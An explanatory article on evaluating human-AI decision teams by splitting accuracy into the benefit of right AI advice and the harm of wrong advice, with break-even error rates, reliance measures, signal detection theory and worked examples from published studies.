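# Measuring human-AI team performance separately for right and wrong AI advice

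## What does it mean to split a team's results by whether the AI was right?

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. Researchers have studied this with dermatologists judging skin lesions, doctors looking for lesions during colonoscopies, and crowd workers trying to spot fake hotel reviews. Human-AI teams are usually evaluated by comparing how often their final decisions are correct with how often people are correct without the AI. This comparison combines two effects. Right advice can help someone avoid a mistake, and wrong advice can mislead someone who would otherwise have been correct. Splitting the results means measuring the first effect on the cases where the AI was right and the second on the cases where it was wrong.

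*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes AI-advised decisions as a cycle of four steps. A case arrives, the AI suggests an action that may be wrong, the person considers both and decides, and a result comes back that depends on how good the decision was. In one example, a doctor decides whether to put a discharged patient into a costly support programme, with an AI that predicts whether the patient will have to return to hospital. Splitting the team's results depends on the last step, because it requires knowing the correct answers, so experimenters usually choose cases whose answers they already know.

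### Terms and a worked example

A case is AI-right if the AI's advice matches the correct answer and AI-wrong if it does not. The AI error rate, e, is the share of cases that are AI-wrong. Because this sorting depends only on whether the advice is correct, it also applies to people who never saw the advice. Unaided accuracy is how often people are correct without the AI, written p1 for AI-right cases and p0 for AI-wrong cases. Assisted accuracy is how often they are correct with the AI, written q1 for AI-right cases and q0 for AI-wrong cases.

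Suppose people work through 100 cases and the AI is right on 80 of them, so e is 20%. The numbers below are made up, and some include fractions of a case because they are averages over many people.

| | Cases | Correct alone | Correct with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 80 | 68 (p1 = 85%) | 73.6 (q1 = 92%) | +5.6 |
| AI wrong | 20 | 8 (p0 = 40%) | 7 (q0 = 35%) | −1 |
| All cases | 100 | 76 (76%) | 80.6 (80.6%) | +4.6 |

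The benefit, B, is the accuracy people gain on the AI-right cases: q1 minus p1, here 7 percentage points. The harm, H, is the accuracy they lose on the AI-wrong cases: p0 minus q0, here 5 points. Each enters the average in proportion to how common its cases are:

change in average accuracy = (1 − e) × B − e × H = 0.8 × 7 − 0.2 × 5 = 4.6 points

So the average rises from 76% to 80.6%, even though people would have done better without the AI on the fifth of cases where it was wrong. The loss doesn't show in the total because there are too few of these cases. If the error rate e were higher, they would count for more, and above some rate the advice would lower the average.

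q0, also called the catch rate, is the share of AI-wrong cases that assisted people still get right. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "error recovery rate" and counts a recovery only when the participant both rejected the AI's answer and chose the correct one. Requiring the correct answer matters when there are more than two possible answers, because someone can see that the AI is wrong and still not find the right answer.

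A low catch rate does not by itself mean a large harm. In the table, people catch only 35% of the AI's errors, but these cases are hard, and people working alone would have got only 40% of them right. Calculating H requires p0, which some studies do not measure. In an experiment by Cohen and colleagues with law-school admission questions, the best of four groups, who saw the AI's answer with a written rationale, caught 47.5% of its errors. All four groups had AI help, so we cannot tell whether that group would have done better or worse alone.

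The same caution applies to over-reliance, which means following wrong advice, and under-reliance, which means rejecting right advice. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, classify decisions by whether the advice is right or wrong and whether the person accepts or rejects it. Over-reliance and under-reliance are the two mistakes among the four combinations. Both terms describe behaviour. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, stress the difference between reliance, which an observer can see in the decisions, and trust, which is an attitude. A person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. Counting cases of over-reliance or under-reliance doesn't show what the person would have done alone. If the cases in the table have only two possible answers, assisted people give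 the AI's wrong answer on 13 of the 20 AI-wrong cases, and all 13 count as over-reliance. But people working alone would have given the same wrong answer on 12 of them, so only one case of harm is attributable to the advice. Researchers using formal measures of reliance try to isolate this harm by recording what people thought before they saw the advice.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. It is one explanation for over-reliance, but a person with no evidence either way may also reasonably follow wrong advice.

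Discrimination is how well a person tells right advice from wrong, as distinct from how willing they are to take advice at all. Neither someone who accepts all advice nor someone who ignores it all is discriminating. The first gets the full benefit of right advice and the full harm of wrong advice, and the second gets neither. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) estimated both discrimination and willingness to take advice from ten datasets covering medical diagnosis, misinformation, online reviews and predictions of rearrest. When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. The gap reflects some discrimination, but not much, and in both cases people mostly stuck with their first answer.

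A person who becomes more willing to take AI advice, but no better at telling right advice from wrong, will usually gain more when the AI is right and lose more when it is wrong. They need to get better at telling the two apart to improve one of these results without worsening the other.

### Three comparisons

A study of a human-AI team can compare the team with the person alone, the team with the AI alone, or the team's results when the AI was right with its results when the AI was wrong. These comparisons inform different decisions, and a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on another.

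Comparing the team with the person alone shows whether the AI helps, and comparing it with the AI alone shows whether the person adds any accuracy. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses "human augmentation" for a team that beats the person alone, and "human-AI synergy" for a team that beats both the person alone and the AI alone. Many other researchers call synergy "complementarity". The team in the worked example narrowly achieves it, scoring 80.6% against the AI's 80%.

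Vaccaro and colleagues discuss two tasks from a single experiment in which teams compared differently with the AI alone. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73% and the team 69%, so the team did much better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the team 90%, so the team did better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves over the AI. Total scores can't test this because they don't measure discrimination, meaning how well people tell right AI advice from wrong.

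The hotel-review pattern is typical. Across 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI teams scored on average 0.64 standard deviations above people alone, but 0.23 below the better of the person or the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with AI agents doing most of the searching and data extraction. The results were similar, with teams scoring 0.53 above people alone and 0.35 below the better of the two. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the newer analysis included a score for the AI alone, so for most of this literature nobody can tell whether the person added anything to what the AI could do alone.

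Using a team that scores below its AI may still be justified, since law or ethics may require a human decision. Where there is a choice, the lower score matters in deciding who should do the work. *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans* (Fügener, Walzner and Gupta, 2025) modelled how to divide image classification between people and AI. It found that the best arrangement gave relatively easy images to the AI, left relatively hard ones to people, and had people use the AI's help where the two performed about equally well.

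None of these totals shows the split. Suppose a second made-up team has the same 100 cases, people and AI, but its assisted accuracy is 95% on the AI-right cases and 23% on the AI-wrong cases. Its average is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 23, which is also 80.6%, so it looks identical to the team in the table when compared with the person alone or the AI alone. But its benefit is 10 points instead of 7, its harm is 17 points instead of 5, and it catches fewer than a quarter of the AI's errors. These differences matter a great deal if the person is there to guard against those errors.

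The pattern is similar in the ten real datasets of Berger and colleagues, where the AI was right 77% of the time. Their estimates imply, by subtraction, that advice raised accuracy by about 5.5 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 5.3 points when it was wrong. These effects were nearly equal in size, so people gained on average only because right advice was more than three times as common as wrong advice.

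The same study tested another method, in which a person and the AI judge a case separately and a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks any tie. This did better than ordinary advice on all ten datasets, but it did much more harm when the AI was wrong. Compared with people working alone, it gained about 16 points when the AI was right and lost about 17 when it was wrong. Whether the gain justifies the loss depends on how often the AI is wrong and on whether mistakes in those cases are more serious than others. An average leaves out the second factor because it weights all mistakes equally.

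### Origins in automation research

The distinction between over-reliance and under-reliance is older than modern AI. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley reviewed how people use automation and named the ways it goes wrong. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can bias people's decisions or lead them to stop monitoring the system properly. Disuse is neglecting automation, which they said is commonly caused by false alarms. They also described abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without regard to the effect on human performance. Over-reliance and under-reliance are narrower versions of misuse and disuse that describe a person's response to a single piece of advice rather than their general handling of a system.

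Two years later, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people with and without an automated aid in a simulated flight task. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

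The aid was correct on 88 of 100 events. On six it failed to announce the event, which allowed errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the automation has not flagged it. On another six it gave a directive that the instruments contradicted, which allowed errors of commission, where people follow the automation without checking or against the evidence in front of them. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid followed about 65% of the false directives. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives the same percentages for the published article.

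The NASA report gives enough data to calculate benefit and harm as defined above. On the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, students with the aid responded correctly to 83.0 on average and students without it to 71.9, or 94% against 82%. Subtracting these from the scores for all 100 events gives the results for the 12 on which the aid failed. Students with the aid got 5.6 of those right and students without it 11.8, or 47% against 99%. The benefit was therefore about 13 points and the harm about 52. Because the aid failed on only 12% of events, the group with the aid still scored higher overall, by 88.7 to 83.7. The abstract of the published article nevertheless describes the participants without automation as outperforming those with it, which is true only of the events on which the aid failed.

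The harm could reach 52 points only because the students could handle those 12 events almost perfectly by themselves. H cannot exceed p0, because advice cannot take away accuracy that people did not have. Skitka's team placed the aid's failures on events that anyone watching the instruments would get right, whereas in the 100-case table the AI fails on cases that people also find hard. The size of the harm therefore depends on the choice of cases as well as on how credulous people are. Experience does not reliably protect people from wrong advice. Aviation Today also describes simulated flights in which nearly all of the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, although they said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

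Many machine-learning studies reported that people decided better when an AI explained its recommendations, but the comparison was with people working alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed a set of these studies in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* and found that in each one the AI alone would have done better than the team. In one study, people told real hotel reviews from fake ones 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI, which scored 87.0% by itself. When the AI is that much more accurate than the person, there is little room for complementarity, because accepting every recommendation beats almost anything else the person could do.

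Bansal and colleagues therefore picked tasks and examples on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, and asked whether the team could beat both. It did when judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, where people alone scored 82%, the AI 84%, and people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence 89%. They then split the team's accuracy by whether the AI had been right, and found that explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, with very little change in overall accuracy.

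## At what AI error rate does advice start to do net harm?

Advice starts to lower average accuracy when the AI is wrong so often that the harm on AI-wrong cases outweighs the benefit on AI-right cases. As the previous section showed, for an AI error rate e, a benefit B and a harm H,

change in average accuracy = (1 − e) × B − e × H

The change is zero when (1 − e) × B equals e × H. Solving for e gives the break-even error rate:

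break-even error rate = B / (B + H)

Advice raises average performance if the AI's error rate is below the break-even rate, and lowers it if the error rate is above. The break-even rate depends only on the ratio of the benefit from right advice to the harm from wrong advice. If the two are equal, it is 50%, and if the harm is four times the benefit, it is 20%. If right advice brings some benefit and wrong advice does no harm, it is 100%, so even a very bad AI could not lower the average.

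The two made-up teams in the previous section had the same average accuracy, but the first breaks even at an AI error rate of 58% and the second at 37%, so the second has much less room for the AI to get worse. In Skitka's flight simulation, the harm from wrong advice was four times the benefit from right advice, so the break-even rate is 20%. The aid failed on 12% of events. For the ten datasets of Berger and colleagues, the break-even rate is about 51% and the actual error rate was 23%.

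These calculations hold B and H fixed while e changes. In practice both may change, because people who notice that an AI is often wrong may stop following it. A break-even rate therefore applies when people respond to the AI's advice as they did in the experiment. It is also an average, and the AI's error rate on some kinds of cases may be well above its overall rate.

Berger and colleagues have a simple model of advice-taking that helps explain why break-even rates differ so much. They assume that people who already agree with the AI keep their answer. Right advice can then help only people who would have been wrong, and wrong advice can hurt only people who would have been right. If someone working alone is correct with probability p on both groups of cases,

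B = (1 − p) × rate of switching to right advice

H = p × rate of switching to wrong advice

At the switching rates in their data, 34% for right advice and 20% for wrong, someone who is right half the time without AI advice would break even at an AI error rate of 63%, and someone who is right 90% of the time would break even at 16%. More skilled people have less to gain from right advice and more to lose from wrong advice, so they need a more accurate AI. Skill could offset this disadvantage if it made people more selective about advice, but Berger and colleagues found no systematic difference between strong and weak performers in how they responded to advice.

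### Puzzles with an AI that is wrong at random

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, report three experiments with 1,372 participants in total. Participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10.

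Participants with AI access could consult GPT-4o, a chatbot, as much or as little as they liked on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. The choice was random, so the puzzles the AI got wrong were no harder on average than the others. One unaided score can therefore be used for both p1 and p0, which is rarely possible when an AI's errors occur naturally.

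Study 1 took place in a laboratory with 359 people, 121 of whom had no AI. Those without AI answered 45.8% of the puzzles correctly. Those with it answered 71.0% correctly when the AI was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Right advice therefore raised accuracy by 25.2 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 14.3, so advice would do net harm if the AI were wrong more than about 64% of the time (25.2 / (25.2 + 14.3)).

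Participants opened the chat on only 54.4% of trials when the AI was right and 52.8% when it was wrong. When they did, they followed right answers 92.7% of the time and wrong answers 79.8% of the time. B and H average over everyone, including people who never opened the chat, so both would probably have been larger if the advice had appeared automatically. Access to the AI also raised people's confidence, which averaged 77.0% with access and 65.3% without. Confidence was not significantly lower among people who happened to get more wrong answers from the AI.

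Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning people adopt the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The follow rates fit that description, although they don't measure how much thought people gave each decision. But the advice still helped on average, even though the AI was wrong about half the time. Participants with access to it scored about 51% overall, about 5 points more than people working alone.

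The break-even error rate is as high as 64% partly because of the task. People solved fewer than half of these puzzles by themselves, so they had a lot to gain from good advice, and many would have given the AI's wrong answer anyway. The break-even rate also varies between people. Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and those who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

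Study 2 gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. All participants had the AI's help on every puzzle except one, placed at random, which measured their unaided accuracy. In a pooled analysis of all three studies, time pressure cut accuracy by 13.5 points without the AI, 13.5 points when the AI was right and 11.3 points when it was wrong. Time pressure therefore left the benefit of right advice unchanged and reduced the harm of wrong advice by only about 2 points.

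Study 3 tested whether paying people for accuracy and giving them feedback would help them handle advice better. Some of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected the AI's answer 42.3% of the time when they consulted it and it was wrong, compared with 20.0% for participants without incentives or feedback. They also followed right answers slightly more often, 92.2% against 87.6%. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) presents this as the more optimistic finding, and quotes Nave describing a good AI system as one that "helps you when it's right and doesn't harm you when it's wrong". In the notation used here, that means a positive B and an H of zero.

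By that standard, the incentives and feedback did not bring people closer to the goal:

| Study 3 | Alone | AI right | AI wrong | B | H | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentives or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 26.1 | 11.7 | 69% |
| Incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 16.8 | 18.7 | 47% |

The catch rate rose by 15 points, but unaided accuracy rose by 22, so the harm from wrong advice grew by 7 points. That increase has a standard error of roughly 5 points, and the unaided scores rest on one puzzle per person, so it may be due to chance. Still, nothing here suggests that the harm fell. With half of the AI's answers wrong, participants with incentives and feedback scored 63.3% with the AI and 64.2% without it, while those without incentives or feedback scored 49.6% and 42.4%. Participants with incentives and feedback did better in every condition, but the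 AI did not raise their average score.

### When does the team beat the AI alone?

An AI error rate below break-even means only that the team does better than people alone. If the AI in Study 1 had been wrong on 10% of puzzles and people had responded to it the same way, they would have scored 0.9 × 71.0 + 0.1 × 31.5, or about 67%. That is 21 points better than they did alone, but the AI by itself would have scored 90%.

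The AI alone is correct on a share 1 − e of cases. The team is correct on (1 − e) × q1 + e × q0, so it beats the AI only if

e × q0 > (1 − e) × (1 − q1)

The left side is the share of all cases in which people correct an AI error, and the right side is the share in which the AI is right but people end up wrong. People must therefore correct more errors than they introduce. In the example, they would correct about 3 errors per 100 puzzles and introduce 26.

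Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, derive the same rule for yes-or-no decisions, where every rejection of the AI's answer either corrects an error or creates one. How often people reject advice is by itself a poor guide to their accuracy. Someone who accepts seven of ten recommendations from an AI that is 70% accurate could reach 100% accuracy by rejecting the three wrong ones, or 40% by rejecting three right ones.

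Solving the inequality for e shows that the team beats the AI only when the AI's error rate is above (1 − q1) / (1 − q1 + q0). Complementarity, where the team beats both the AI and the human working alone, therefore requires an error rate between this rate and the break-even rate.

| | Beats the AI alone if e is above | Beats people alone if e is below | Actual e |
|---|---|---|---|
| First made-up team | 19% | 58% | 20% |
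| Second made-up team | 18% | 37% | 20% |
| Flight simulation | 11% | 20% | 12% |
| Puzzles, Study 1 | 48% | 64% | about 50% |
| Puzzles, Study 3, no incentives or feedback | 51% | 69% | about 50% |
| Puzzles, Study 3, incentives and feedback | 29% | 47% | about 50% |

In Study 1, the team could beat both the person alone and the AI alone only when the AI was wrong about half the time or more, and few people would choose to use such an AI. Incentives and feedback look better on this comparison than on the previous one, because they lowered the error rate at which people start to improve on the AI from 51% to 29%. With them, people corrected more of the AI's errors and changed fewer of its right answers to wrong ones.

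Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove formal conditions for complementarity, which they call synergy. They record whether the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision were each right or wrong, which gives eight possible patterns. By their most general theorem, synergy occurs exactly when two inequalities between the frequencies of these patterns hold. If the first answer measures unaided accuracy, the inequalities rearrange into the two conditions above, that people correct more AI errors than they introduce and that (1 − e) × B exceeds e × H.

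If the AI is more accurate than people, and people never abandon an answer that the AI shares, then synergy requires only that people are right more often than wrong when they stick to their own answer against the AI's. Campagner and colleagues call this condition Human Correction.

They checked the conditions on data from seven clinical studies and found synergy in three. In one of those, endoscopists looking at colorectal lesions corrected 1,199 AI errors and misjudged 424 cases that the AI had right. In a study of knee scans without synergy, radiologists corrected 203 AI errors and introduced 249 new ones. The AI was more accurate than the clinicians in all four studies without synergy and slightly less accurate in the other three.

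Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI erodes people's willingness to correct it. In their data, however, the radiologists fell short of the AI mainly because they ignored its good advice. They kept a wrong answer against right advice 238 times out of 284, and gave up a right answer for wrong advice 21 times out of 223. In the other three studies without synergy, clinicians also made the first mistake far more often than the second.

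Even if people's behaviour doesn't change, it becomes harder for the team to beat the AI as the AI's error rate, e, falls, because people have fewer errors to correct and more right answers to wrongly reject. Unless people accept every piece of right advice, there is some level of AI accuracy above which the team does worse than the AI. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a model in which people overlook how much the AI's information overlaps with their own. If the overlap is large, the AI alone becomes the best choice as soon as it is more capable than the person. If the overlap is moderate, the AI alone is best only when it is more capable by some margin, because its advice still improves the person's decisions.

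### When some mistakes cost more than others

The formulas so far give every case the same weight. But an AI that screens scans might err mainly by missing tumours, while its right advice mostly spares healthy patients a follow-up test. Suppose a correct decision on an AI-wrong case is worth k times as much as one on an AI-right case. The harm then counts k times as much, and

break-even error rate = B / (B + k × H)

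With the results of Study 1, the break-even error rate falls from 64% to 47% if k is 2, and to 15% if k is 10. It may be easier to start from a known error rate e and calculate how large k can be before the advice does more harm than good. That limit is (1 − e) × B / (e × H), which for these puzzles is about 16 when the AI is wrong 10% of the time and about 174 when it is wrong 1% of the time.

The same weighting makes it easier to justify keeping a person involved, because each AI error that people correct also counts k times as much. In the example with a 10% error rate, the team scored 67% and the AI alone 90%, but the team is still the better choice if k is above about 8. If k is between about 8 and 16, the team is better than both the AI alone and people alone.

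Making all mistakes more serious does not change the break-even error rate. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, give a team one point for a correct decision and subtract a penalty for a wrong one, whoever was responsible. A larger penalty increases the benefit of right advice and the harm of wrong advice by the same factor. The break-even rate moves only if mistakes are more or less serious when the AI is wrong than when it is right.

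Bansal and colleagues also subtract points for the effort of solving a case without the AI, so accepting some harm can make sense. In one of their examples, a person always gets the right answer alone but loses half a point for the effort, while a mistake loses one point. That person should accept any recommendation that is at least 75% likely to be right. Their accuracy will fall, but the effort they save is worth more than the points they lose to mistakes.

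People may also save effort by not looking for more evidence. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models someone who sees the AI's advice and then decides how much more information to gather, given the effort it takes. Even informative advice can make their decisions worse on average, because it can leave them sure enough to stop looking when another test or document would have improved the decision. If mistakes mainly harm someone else, as they often do with patients or loan applicants, the saved effort may not justify the worse decisions.

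## How do researchers measure whether people follow right advice and reject wrong advice?

Benefit and harm are averages, so they don't show how people respond when advice contradicts their own answer. To find out, researchers usually ask each person for an answer, show them the AI's advice, and then let them keep or change their answer. Each decision falls into one of the eight combinations of right and wrong introduced in the previous section.

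Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, count only the four combinations in which the person and the AI disagree at first:

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Schemmer and colleagues' name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance, or under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
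| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Incorrect AI reliance, or over-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right or wrong | Not counted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right or wrong | Not counted |

Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the AI agrees with a person's first answer. If the person then keeps that answer, nobody can tell whether they relied on the AI or on themselves. If they change it, they are relying on neither.

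Over-reliance is therefore a narrower term here than in the opening section, where it meant following any wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues count only answers that change from right to wrong. They see an ethical difference between a mistake that the AI's advice led someone to make and one the person would have made anyway.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues define two rates. Relative AI reliance is how often people correct a wrong initial answer after receiving right advice. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep a right initial answer after receiving wrong advice. Someone who always followed the right advice and rejected the wrong advice in these cases would score 100% on both.

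The two rates fit into the previous section's formulas for benefit and harm. With unaided accuracy measured separately for AI-right and AI-wrong cases, those formulas become

B = (1 − p1) × relative AI reliance

H = p0 × (1 − relative self-reliance)

The two made-up teams from the opening section both average 80.6% accuracy, but their reliance rates differ. The first team has a relative AI reliance of 47% and a relative self-reliance of 88%. The second team's rates are 67% and 58%, so it corrects more of its own mistakes but gives up many more right answers.

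Schemmer and colleagues tested the rates on 199 people recruited online, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and answered again. About half of the participants also saw which words had most influenced the AI. The AI was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers picked the reviews so that it was right on exactly half of them.

| | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice |
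|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 29.6% | 71.9% | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Advice with highlighted words | 38.9% | 69.5% | 53.9% | 56.3% |

People who saw only the advice adopted it 30% of the time when it was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong (100 minus 71.9). Schemmer and colleagues took the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the nearly equal adoption rates suggest they could not. People kept most of their right answers because they usually kept their answers, whether right or wrong.

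With highlighted words, people adopted right advice 39% of the time and wrong advice 31% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues argue that the highlighting did more than make people more willing to take advice, because if it had only done that, relative self-reliance would have fallen significantly. But relative self-reliance did fall by 2.4 points, and with standard errors of about 3 points, the experiment could not rule out a larger fall.

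### Why one score can mislead

The simplest way to combine the two rates into a single score for appropriate reliance is to average them, but the average doesn't distinguish a person who accepts all advice (following 100% of right advice and rejecting 0% of wrong advice) from one who ignores it all (0% and 100%). Both score 50%.

A combined score can also rise when people get no better at telling right advice from wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points with one form of advice and 3.8 points with another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect of explanations on how often people followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The paper warns against reading the higher score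 as a sign that people got better at telling the two apart. A small increase in people's general willingness to follow advice would also raise the score if most of the advice was right.

The rates can move in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations that showed examples with explanations that showed which features the AI had used. Relative AI reliance was higher with examples than with features alone, by somewhere between 0.3 and 32.9 points. Relative self-reliance was lower with examples than with no explanation, by somewhere between 1.0 and 24.6 points. These ranges are too wide to tell which effect was larger, but they suggest that examples made people more willing to take both right and wrong advice.

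### The signal detection view

Psychologists have long had a method for separating how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they give one of the two answers. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) explains it with a memory test in which people see 25 faces and later pick them out from 25 new ones. One person recognises 84% of the old faces and rejects 84% of the new ones, an average of 84%. Another recognises 98% of the old faces but rejects only 50% of the new ones, an average of 74%. The second person may just be readier to say "old", even though the lower average makes their memory look worse.

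In this theory, each face produces a feeling of familiarity, which is stronger on average for old faces but varies from face to face. People say "old" when the feeling is stronger than some threshold. If familiarity follows a bell curve for old faces and another of the same width for new ones, the distance between the two peaks measures how well a person can tell old faces from new ones. This distance, in standard deviations, is called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). Both people in Wixted's example have a d′ of about 2, so their memories are equally good and only their thresholds differ.

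*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who check an AI's output for errors. It distinguishes sensitivity, how well people detect errors, from response bias, how readily they report an error given the same evidence. Errors can include unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, but researchers must choose a standard of fairness before they can say whether a person was right to object to an output as unfair. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) uses the same idea in a framework for human oversight. It describes monitoring as a search for cues that something is wrong, which people can miss because of poor attention, motivation or training.

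Berger and colleagues use signal detection to describe how people respond to advice they disagree with. Following right advice is a hit and following wrong advice is a false alarm. The hit rate is therefore the same as relative AI reliance, and the false alarm rate is 100% minus relative self-reliance. From these two rates they calculate

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

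Here z converts a rate to a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. d′ measures how well someone distinguishes right advice from wrong, and is 0 for someone who follows both equally often. c measures willingness to take advice. It is positive for someone who tends to reject advice, negative for someone who tends to accept it, and 0 for someone with no leaning.

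Langer and colleagues treat an AI error as the signal, so a hit means catching an error. Swapping the labels this way leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c. A positive c can therefore mean reluctance to take advice in one paper and reluctance to reject it in another, so comparing studies requires checking which labels each one used.

The formulas give a d′ of 1.07 and a c of 0.62 for the first made-up team, and a d′ of 0.62 and a c of −0.12 for the second. The first team is better at telling right advice from wrong, but the second compensates by taking more advice from an AI that is usually right.

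### From individual responses to team accuracy

In Berger and colleagues' model, a final answer is right in three situations: the person and the AI were both right, the person was right and rejected wrong advice, or the person was wrong and adopted right advice. If someone working alone is right with probability p,

team accuracy = p × (1 − e) + p × e × (1 − false alarm rate) + (1 − p) × (1 − e) × hit rate

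Across their ten datasets, the AI was right 77% of the time. Right advice contradicted the person in 21% of all cases, and people adopted it 34% of the time. Wrong advice contradicted a right answer in 13% of all cases, and people rejected it 80% of the time. Out of every 100 cases, this gives:

- 56 in which the person and the AI were both right (77 − 21)
- 10.4 in which the person was right and rejected wrong advice (13 × 0.80)
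- 7.1 in which the person was wrong and adopted right advice (21 × 0.34)

The total is 73.5 correct cases. Without advice, people would have got 69 right (56 + 13), so they gained 7.1 cases from right advice and lost 2.6 to wrong advice (13 × 0.20).

With p at 69% and the AI's errors independent of the person's, the formula predicts that right advice would contradict people in 24% of cases and wrong advice in 16%. The observed figures are lower because people and the AI tend to make mistakes on the same cases. People alone were right on about 73% of the cases the AI got right (p1) and 57% of the cases it got wrong (p0), so the formula is more accurate with p1 and p0 in place of p.

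The adoption rates of 34% and 20% give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, which means weak discrimination and a strong leaning towards first answers. The model makes it possible to estimate what would happen if only one of these changed:

| | Adopt right advice | Adopt wrong advice | Gain | Loss | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As observed | 34% | 20% | 7.1 | 2.6 | +4.5 |
| Same discrimination, no leaning either way (c = 0) | 58% | 42% | 12.3 | 5.4 | +6.9 |
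| Double the discrimination, same leaning (d′ = 0.86) | 42% | 15% | 8.9 | 1.9 | +7.0 |
| Adopt all advice | 100% | 100% | 21.0 | 13.0 | +8.0 |

Making people more open to advice and making them twice as discriminating would raise average accuracy by about the same amount. But making them more open would double the loss from wrong advice, while making them more discriminating would cut it by more than a quarter. Because the AI is more accurate than the people, adopting all its advice gives the highest average accuracy of the four cases, but it also causes by far the largest loss from wrong advice.

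The table also shows why accuracy on disagreements is a poor summary. Some researchers report only this measure, which is how often people end up right after first disagreeing with the AI. In these data, people ended up right in 52% of disagreements. Someone who always switched to the AI's answer would score 62% without telling right advice from wrong.

Which change would help most depends on the task. Berger and colleagues found that in the hotel-review dataset, where the AI was 87% accurate and people 51%, people would have done much better just by taking more advice. In a dataset of book reviews, where people were 88% accurate and the AI 84%, people had no overall tendency to take too much or too little advice, so only getting better at telling right advice from wrong could have made much difference.

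These calculations are rough. Four of the ten datasets don't include people's first answers, so Berger and colleagues inferred the adoption rates by comparing people who had advice with a separate group without it. The gain of 7.1 and loss of 2.6 per 100 cases would imply a benefit of about 9 points on AI-right cases and a harm of about 11 points on AI-wrong cases. The direct comparison with people working alone, reported in the opening section, gave about 5.5 and 5.3 points. It is the better guide to the size of benefit and harm because it requires no assumptions about how people reached their answers.

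Careful people can also have a low d′. Hits can come only from cases that the person first got wrong, and someone who doesn't know enough to answer a question may be unable to tell that the AI's answer is correct.

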